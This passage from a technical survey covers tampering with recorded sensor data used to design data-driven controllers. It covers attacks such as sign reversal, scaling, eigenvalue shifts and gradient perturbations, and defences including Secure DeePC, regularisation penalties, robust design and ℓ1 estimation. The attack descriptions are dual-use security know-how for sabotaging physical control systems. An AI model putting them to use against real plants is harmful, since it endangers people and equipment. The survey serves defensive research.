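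The second result is that the unprotected outputs do not help a designer who wants a worst-case guarantee. For any plant that fits the protected data, an attack could account for the whole difference between that plant's outputs and the unprotected records. The unprotected records therefore rule out none of these plants, and a designer can get the best possible guarantee without using those records. If no output is protected, every plant remains possible, and stability cannot be guaranteed because no single gain stabilises every plant. A designer who thinks an attack unlikely may still reasonably use the unprotected data, since the result concerns only the worst case.

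The third result concerns hard safety limits, such as a maximum speed. If the speed data is unprotected, some plant that fits the dataset will violate the limit, so the designer cannot use the dataset to guarantee that the true plant will respect it. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that designers should protect the data for every output that has a hard safety limit.

### Rebuilding the altered record

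Shinohara and colleagues use these results to design Secure DeePC, a version of data-enabled predictive control. It works in three steps:

1. The controller starts with the protected records only, and adds a small random signal to its inputs so that they vary enough.
2. Once they do, it uses live measurements from all the sensors to learn how the unprotected outputs depend on recent inputs and protected outputs. It applies this relationship to the protected part of the old record and reconstructs what the unprotected part should have been. Subtracting the reconstruction from the stored values gives the attack itself.
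3. The controller then plans with the reconstructed record and all the constraints.

The relationship exists because a long enough stretch of recent inputs and protected outputs is assumed to determine the current state, and therefore every other output. This detection does not contradict the impossibility result, because it uses live measurements, which are outside information.

Under certain conditions, Secure DeePC matches a predictive controller with an exact model after a finite time, with probability one. The plant must be controllable, the window of recent measurements must have at least n steps, and the stored inputs must vary enough. The planning problem must have a solution when the controller switches to the reconstructed record and at every later step. The live measurements must be free of tampering, and both they and the stored data must be free of noise.

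The simulation used an inverted pendulum on a cart, sampled every 0.1 seconds. The cart's position and the pendulum's angle were protected outputs, so the attacker could alter only the record of the cart's velocity. The attacker subtracted the position from the velocity throughout a 120-step record. A standard regularised DeePC controller using the altered record diverged in all 20 trials, which began from different starting positions. A controller using only the protected outputs followed the reference well but exceeded the velocity limit at about 5 and 15 seconds. Secure DeePC slightly exceeded the limit at the start, but stayed within every limit once it had reconstructed the record.

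In this example, the theory guarantees enough variation in the live inputs after 39 steps, or about 4 seconds. Discarding the old record and waiting for enough live data to replace it would require at least 67 input samples. The reconstruction therefore shortens the wait, but it still relies mostly on live data.

The lack of noise matters a great deal here because the random signal added to the inputs was at most 0.0001 in size, so ordinary sensor noise could easily mask its effect. Shinohara and colleagues acknowledge that exact reconstruction is generally impossible with noise and leave that case for future work.

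### A weak check on the plant's response

The detector that Anand assumes limits the ratio of recorded state to input. It gives the designer some outside information, since the designer can choose the threshold γ from prior knowledge or from short records known to be clean.

The detector is weak because it only reacts to readings that are too large. If an attacker divides every state reading by ten in the one-state system with A = 1.2 and B = 1, the ratio also falls to a tenth, so the altered record passes whenever the clean one would. The altered record fits A = 1.2, B = 0.1 exactly, which with Q = R = 1 leads to the same destabilising gain of −3.84 as the altered reading of 1.34. A lower limit on the ratio might catch this attack, but it would miss one that reverses the sign of every reading, because that leaves the ratio unchanged. The threshold is also hard to set for an unstable plant,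 because the ratio in a clean record tends to grow with the length of the experiment.

Anand also proposes a countermeasure to the attack that adds the same constant to every state reading. The designer would choose the inputs so that some combination of the recorded inputs and states is constant over time. Anand expects the attack to then make the rows of Γ dependent, but this happens for at most one value of the added constant. For example, the two-step record X = (1, 1.2), U = (0, −1) has such a combination, but the rows become dependent only if the attacker adds −1.

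### Information that restores detection

A clean record that is long enough to set γ can be put to better use. The designer can compute Â and B̂ from the suspect data and check whether they predict the clean steps. Each prediction is wrong by

(A − Â)x + (B − B̂)u

If an attacker has reversed the signs of the one-state record, a clean step without input shows no error because Â is correct, but a step with an input of 0.1 gives an error of 0.2. Without noise, n + m clean steps with independent states and inputs would expose any error in Â or B̂, but they would also be enough to design the controller without the original record. With noise, a short clean record may be too imprecise for designing a controller but still accurate enough to expose a large change.

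*Detection and Identification of Sensor Attacks Using Partially Attack-Free Data* (Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg, 2025) gives conditions for finding attacks when part of the record is clean, or when the operator knows how many sensors the plant can lose before the rest no longer determine its state. An algorithm in *Data-Driven Identification of Attack-free Sensors in Networked Control Systems* (2023) uses attack-free trajectories to find the sensors an attacker has not altered. Its extension to live data without such trajectories covers only attacks that delay or replay genuine readings.

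The designer can also test the new controller briefly before putting it into service. In the one-state example with an eigenvalue shift of −2, the designer expects a closed-loop eigenvalue of −0.34, but the true one is 1.66. Starting from x = 0.1, the next state should be −0.034 but is 0.166. The designer can therefore see the mismatch after one step, long before the state becomes dangerously large.

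A trial like this checks the closed loop but not whether the gain is optimal. Suppose the altered data give A = 0.862 and B = 0.155, while the true values are still 1.2 and 1. With Q = R = 1, the designer computes a gain of −0.4 and expects a closed loop of 0.8. The true closed loop is also 0.8, so the trial matches the prediction, but the cost is 65% above the optimum. Adding a small extra input during the trial would expose the error, because the plant would respond to it more than six times as strongly as expected.

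A fresh trial also helps if an attacker disturbed the plant during the original experiment but has since stopped. After deployment, the designer can keep comparing each new state with the prediction. This requires untampered live readings, since an attacker who still controls the sensors could make them match the prediction. A mismatch could also come from wear or nonlinear behaviour, so it does not prove tampering, but it is a good reason to take the controller out of service.

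## Which design methods resist perturbed data, and at what cost?

Some design methods tolerate a limited amount of tampering with the data. Adding a penalty to the objective makes the gain less sensitive to errors in the data, but guarantees little. Robust design guarantees stability for every error up to a stated size, but usually makes the controller perform worse.

### Two penalties

Direct design is fragile partly because G can have very large entries, which amplify small errors in the data. In the three-step record of the system with A = 1.2 and B = 1, X = (1, 1.2, 0.44), U = (0, −1, 0) and Z = (1.2, 0.44, 0.528). If the last reading is 0.53 instead of 0.528, the weights G = (265, 0, −600) multiply the 0.002 error by 600 and give XG = 1, UG = 0 and ZG = 0. According to the perturbed data, the plant comes to rest in one step without any control, so no design could have a lower quadratic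 cost. Without control, the state actually grows by a fifth at every step.

The certainty-equivalence penalty adds γ‖ΠG‖² to the objective, where Π = I − Γ†Γ picks out the part of G that has no effect on the gain. In the example, γ = 0.0001 adds about 43 to the cost of the absurd solution, while a sensible design with Q = R = 1 costs about 1.95. If the penalty removes this part of G altogether, then G = Γ†[K; I], and the apparent closed loop is

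ZG = ZΓ†[K; I] = [B̂ Â][K; I] = Â + B̂K

Indirect design computes the control loop from least-squares estimates of the system. Dörfler and colleagues prove that direct design with a penalty gives exactly the same loop once the penalty weight γ is large enough, if the penalty uses the norm itself and not its square. On noise-free data the penalty does not change the gain, so it does not reduce performance.

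Least squares averages out random errors but not errors that are consistent with each other. The penalty also has no effect when the record has only n + m steps, because Π is then zero. The two-experiment record of the system with a = 1.1 and b = 0.1 is an example, and lowering one of its readings by 0.05 destabilised the loop.

The robustness penalty adds τ trace(N) to the objective, where N = GPGᵀ as before and τ is a weight. De Persis and Tesi (2020), in *Low-complexity Learning of Linear Quadratic Regulators from Noisy Data*, show why N matters. Write Z̃, X̃ and Ũ for the data the designer receives, and W = Z̃ − AX̃ − BŨ for their mismatch with the true system. The true closed loop is (Z̃ − W)G, and its Lyapunov expression differs from the designer's by

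Ψ = WNWᵀ − Z̃NWᵀ − WNZ̃ᵀ

If no eigenvalue of Ψ exceeds 1 − 1/c for some c ≥ 1, the gain stabilises the true system, and the true cost is at most c times the cost the designer computed. For example, if the eigenvalues are at most one half, the true cost is at most double the computed cost. The proof requires no assumptions about the statistics of W, so it also covers a mismatch chosen by an attacker. The designer does not know W, but can keep Ψ small by keeping N small.

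Unlike the certainty-equivalence penalty, this one applies to all of G. When ΠG = 0, it equals

τ trace((ΓΓᵀ)⁻¹[K; I]P[K; I]ᵀ)

so it penalises most heavily the use of inputs and states that the experiment barely excited. For the two-experiment record, ΓΓᵀ is the identity matrix, and the penalty simply adds τ to both Q and R. With Q = 1 and a negligible R, it has the following effect:

| Weight τ | Gain on clean data | Extra cost on clean data | Tolerated drop in the 0.1 reading |
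|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11 | 0 | 0.048 |
| 0.001 | −10.1 | 0.8% | 0.065 |
| 0.01 | −7.1 | 18% | 0.089 |

A small penalty is a bargain here because the cost is flat at its minimum, while the tolerance improves by about a third.

### What the penalties achieved in tests

In 2023 Sasahara compared the two penalties on the inverted pendulum, with γ = 0.1 and τ = 10⁻⁵, which gave almost equal closed-loop costs. The robustness penalty did better at every perturbation size. The comparison covered one plant and one pair of weights, and the input weight R was only 10⁻⁵. A penalty that acts like extra input weight probably helped more there than it would in a design with a larger R.

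The ranking is less clear against random disturbances. Dörfler and colleagues found that the robustness penalty performed better when the data were very noisy but worse otherwise, and that combining both penalties worked very well. According to *On Tikhonov Regularization for Direct and Indirect Data-Driven LQR Control* (2026), a newer penalty by Zhao and coauthors is equivalent to a mixture of the two.

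The 2025 tests used only the certainty-equivalence penalty, on six systems with 20 trials per setting. Sasahara increased γ a hundredfold in each system and repeated the iterated gradient attack, whose limit is relative to the data:

| System | Perturbation size | γ | Attack success rate | Cost relative to optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor position | 0.1% | 0.01 to 1 | 1.00 to 0.30 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
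| Suspension | 0.01% | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 1.00 to 0.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.1% | 0.01 to 1 | 1.00 to 0.05 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Aircraft pitch | 0.001% | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 1.00 to 0.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Ball and beam | 0.1% | 0.001 to 0.1 | 1.00 to 0.05 | 1.03 to 1.00 |
| Triple tank | 1% | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 1.00 to 0.30 | 1.06 to 1.00 |

The last column comes from data with random noise rather than attacked data, so it does not show how well the surviving controllers perform after an attack. Under noise, a stronger penalty either improved performance or left it unchanged. For the pendulum, the average cost fell from 6.22 times the optimum at γ = 0.0001 to the optimum at γ = 100. So a designer with noisy data has good reason to use the penalty even without an attacker.

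These test results do not guarantee robustness. When an attack fails in all 20 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 17%. The attack is also a local search, so a penalty may make destabilising perturbations harder to find without removing them. Protection at one perturbation size also does not carry over to larger ones. With γ = 1, the attack still succeeded often in most of the six systems at sizes between 0.1% and 1%.

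The weight is also hard to choose. *Direct Data-Driven Discounted Infinite Horizon Linear Quadratic Regulator with Robustness Guarantees* (2024) argues that such weights are difficult to tune and that robustness is analyzed only after the design. In the six systems, the γ that reduced the success rate ranged from 0.001 to 1, and a designer with only one, possibly altered, record cannot run the attack experiments needed to find the right value.

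Penalties mainly hinder an attacker who makes small changes and relies on the design being sensitive to them. They cannot stop the eigenvalue shift of Digge and colleagues when |δ| ≥ 2, because no gain then stabilises both the apparent system and the true one.

### One gain for every system that fits

Robust design assumes a limit ε on the change in each data entry. Many pairs (A, B) could have produced the received data after changes within this limit. The designer looks for a single gain that stabilises all of them. If the limit is correct, the true system is among them, so the gain stabilises it too.

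To turn this into a solvable problem, stack the changes Δ_Z, Δ_X and Δ_U into one matrix Δ with 2n + m rows and T columns. If no entry exceeds ε, the squares of all entries add up to at most (2n + m)Tε². This sum is the trace of ΔΔᵀ, and the largest eigenvalue cannot exceed the trace, so

ΔΔᵀ ⪯ (2n + m)Tε² I

For any pair A, B that fits the data after the changes, the mismatch is

Z̃ − AX̃ − BŨ = Δ_Z − AΔ_X − BΔ_U = [I −A −B]Δ

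Multiplying each side by its own transpose and using the bound on ΔΔᵀ gives

(Z̃ − AX̃ − BŨ)(Z̃ − AX̃ − BŨ)ᵀ ⪯ (2n + m)Tε²(I + AAᵀ + BBᵀ)

This is a quadratic matrix inequality whose only unknowns are A and B. It rules out any pair (A, B) whose mismatch with the data is larger than the permitted changes could cause. The terms AAᵀ and BBᵀ appear because A and B multiply the errors in the recorded states and inputs.

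Stability is a second quadratic condition on A and B. It requires a positive definite P with

P − (A + BK)P(A + BK)ᵀ ≻ 0

The designer needs a single K and P for which every pair that satisfies the first condition also satisfies the second. Kaminaga and Sasahara (2025), in *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation*, call the data informative for quadratic stabilisation when such a K and P exist.

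The test for informativity moves every term in the first condition to one side, which gives a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. If subtracting some multiple α ≥ 0 of that matrix from the left side of the stability condition always leaves a positive definite matrix, then every possible pair is stable. Setting Y = KP makes this requirement linear in P, Y and α, so a semidefinite program can solve it.

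The converse, that the program finds a gain whenever the data are informative, is harder to prove. Kaminaga and Sasahara prove it for the case where the only limit on the changes is their total energy, and show that the quadratic inequality then describes exactly the set of possible systems. Unlike earlier proofs, theirs does not assume that the data are large compared with the noise. Earlier proofs needed that assumption to ensure that the set of possible systems had a convenient shape.

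The program can succeed even when the record does not determine the system. In a simulation of an aircraft with four states and two inputs, the record had five steps, too few for Γ to have full row rank, and the experiment never used the second input. The perturbation affected only the state measurements. The program still found a stabilising gain, which leaves the second input at zero.

### The price of the guarantee

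Sasahara's robust design adds this condition to the LQR program and minimises the cost for the apparent system. The table gives the resulting cost relative to the optimal one. A dash means that the program found no gain:

| System | ε = 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor position | 1.05 | 1.42 | – | – |
| Suspension | 1.01 | 1.24 | 5.62 | – |
| Inverted pendulum | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.38 | – |
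| Aircraft pitch | 1.20 | 3.21 | – | – |
| Ball and beam | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| Triple tank | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | – |

At a perturbation size of 1%, the program found no feedback gain for any system. At the sizes used to test the penalty, robust design produced no controller for the motor, the pendulum or the tanks, and its control cost for the other three systems was between 2.86 and 5.62 times the optimum. For the aircraft, a guarantee against perturbations little larger than the rounding error of a 16-bit sensor would triple the control cost.

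Sasahara's program is conservative partly because it replaces the limit on each entry with a bound on total energy. The bound on ΔΔᵀ is exact when every entry changes by +ε, but it also allows changes that the original limit forbids, such as one that puts all the energy into a single reading. The suspension record has 120 entries, so the program guards against a change of √120 ε, or about 11ε, in any one of them. When the limit is relative, the program also applies the largest entry in the dataset to all three matrices. It does not account for most states appearing in both X and Z.

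In the one-state example with a = 1.1 and b = 0.1, suppose each of the six entries in the clean record may be off by as much as ε. The gain −11 stabilises every possible system up to ε ≈ 0.038, but the program based on total energy finds a gain only up to about 0.025, so it misses a safe gain between those two values.

Kaminaga and Sasahara reduce this loss by keeping a separate limit for each entry. They enclose the permitted changes in a set described by one quadratic inequality, and optimize that set and the gain together. This multiplies two unknowns, which would normally make the problem hard to solve, but rescaling one variable removes the product.

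They compared this joint method with one that first chooses an enclosing set of approximately minimal volume and then looks for a gain. On a one-state system with ε = 0.15, only the joint method found a gain, even though its set of possible systems was larger, so the shape of the set matters more than its size. On the aircraft model, with 50 datasets for each ε, the joint method found a gain far more often for ε between about 0.0016 and 0.0025. It would probably fill some of the gaps in Sasahara's table, but the perturbation sizes are not comparable because the aircraft test drew each recorded state independently instead of following one trajectory.

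Underestimating ε is more dangerous than overestimating it. Suppose an attacker lowers the 0.1 reading in the two-experiment record to 0.05 and the designer assumes ε = 0.01. The set of possible systems then excludes the true one. With a negligible input weight, the robust program returns a gain of −22 that provably stabilises every system in the set, but the true closed loop is −1.1, which is unstable. If the designer assumes ε = 0.05, the program returns no gain, because the record then also fits a plant on which the input has no effect.

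If ε is correct, robust design stops even a white-box attacker from destabilising the system. The attacker may still prevent the designer from obtaining any controller, but the designer can see that failure and repeat the experiment. The same theory covers disturbances of the plant during the experiment if the assumed limit includes them. It does not cover the large changes that most data-only attackers make.

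### Better experiments

Larger inputs help when the attacker's changes have an absolute limit, because the error that the one-state design tolerates grows in proportion to the input. When the limit is relative, scaling up the whole experiment does not help, because the permitted changes grow with it. The designer can then only balance the experiment better, so that no combination of states and inputs stays small while others become large. If an attacker injects feedback Fx into the plant, the injected signal also grows with the states.

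Longer records help against random errors. Kaminaga and Sasahara increased the record for the aircraft model from 10 to 1,000 steps, using 500 datasets at each length and drawing perturbations at random from the permitted set. The average guaranteed performance approached that of a design with a known model. In long records, random perturbations leave a mismatch almost as large as the limit allows, which rules out most other systems and probably explains the improvement. But an attacker can alter the record so that it fits a linear system exactly, and the set of possible systems then stays about the same size however long the record is. A longer record therefore stops only an attacker who is limited to altering a fixed number of entries.

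### Keeping the record secret

Keeping the data secret weakens Sasahara's grey-box attacker, who has to guess the data, and stops the eigenvalue-shift attack, which requires reading the recorded states. Hiding the design settings matters less, because the gradient attack also worked without knowing γ.

An attacker can reverse the sign of every reading without knowing the data, so keeping the data secret does not prevent this attack. Secrecy also helps little when an attacker alters a stored file, because someone who can write to the file can usually read it as well. Checking the data for tampering, for example with a digital signature, is a more direct defense, but it cannot detect changes made before signing. If an attacker can still change some stored outputs without limit, the designer can use Secure DeePC, the method of Shinohara and colleagues.

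### Ignoring a few corrupted samples

Some attackers can change only a few readings, but by any amount. Least squares is vulnerable to such attacks because it squares the errors. Suppose four one-step experiments on the system with A = 1.2 all start from x = 1 without input, and an attacker changes one result from 1.2 to 5. Least squares averages the results and gives Â = 2.15. The ℓ1 estimator, which minimises the sum of absolute errors, takes their median and gives 1.2, even if the attacker changes the result to a million instead of 5.

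This protection depends on which readings the attacker can change. With one state and no input, the ℓ1 estimate is a weighted median of the ratios between successive states, each weighted by the size of the earlier state. If the state grows by 20% at each step, the last four steps carry more than half the total weight, however long the record is. An attacker who can rewrite only the last four entries of Z therefore controls the estimate. Several short experiments would spread the weight more evenly.

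*System Identification from Partial Observations under Adversarial Attacks* (Kim and Lavaei, 2025) studies ℓ1 estimation when the designer sees only outputs, not the full state. Attacks can be of any size and occur at each step with probability on the order of 1/k, where k is the largest model order the designer wants to estimate. If the system's own response dies out completely after finitely many steps, the estimator recovers exactly how the outputs respond to past inputs. For other systems, the error falls exponentially as k grows, but the theorem then holds only if attacks are rarer.

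Least squares handles ordinary noise well when there is no attack, which complicates the choice of estimator. The Huber estimator squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. *Huber-based Robust System Identification with Near-Optimal Guarantees Across Independent and Adversarial Regimes* (2026) proves that the Huber estimator's error under sparse attacks stays below a constant, but this bound does not guarantee that more data will remove the error.

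*Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2025) considers an attacker who can completely rewrite a fraction η of many recorded trajectories. The method divides the trajectories into groups, estimates the system from each group, and combines the estimates with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to them. The attack adds an error of order √η. But the proof requires η to be below a limit that shrinks with the square of the system's dimension, so the tolerated fraction may be very small for large systems.

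Checking whether a particular data record is safe can also be hard. According to *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (2025), the usual conditions for exact recovery when a few measurements are corrupted are restrictive, and many authors report that verifying them is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The paper shows that some combinations of the unknowns may be recoverable even when the whole set is not. In a control problem, the data could then still determine how the plant responds to one input but not to another.

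These estimators do little against the gradient attacks, which change every entry slightly and leave no clean majority. Robust design is instead vulnerable to gross errors, because a single one can exceed any ε for which the program finds a gain. To guard against both, a designer could use a corruption-tolerant estimate to find and discard the gross errors, then apply robust design to the remaining data. The guarantee would hold only if the first step removed every gross error and the remaining changes were within ε.
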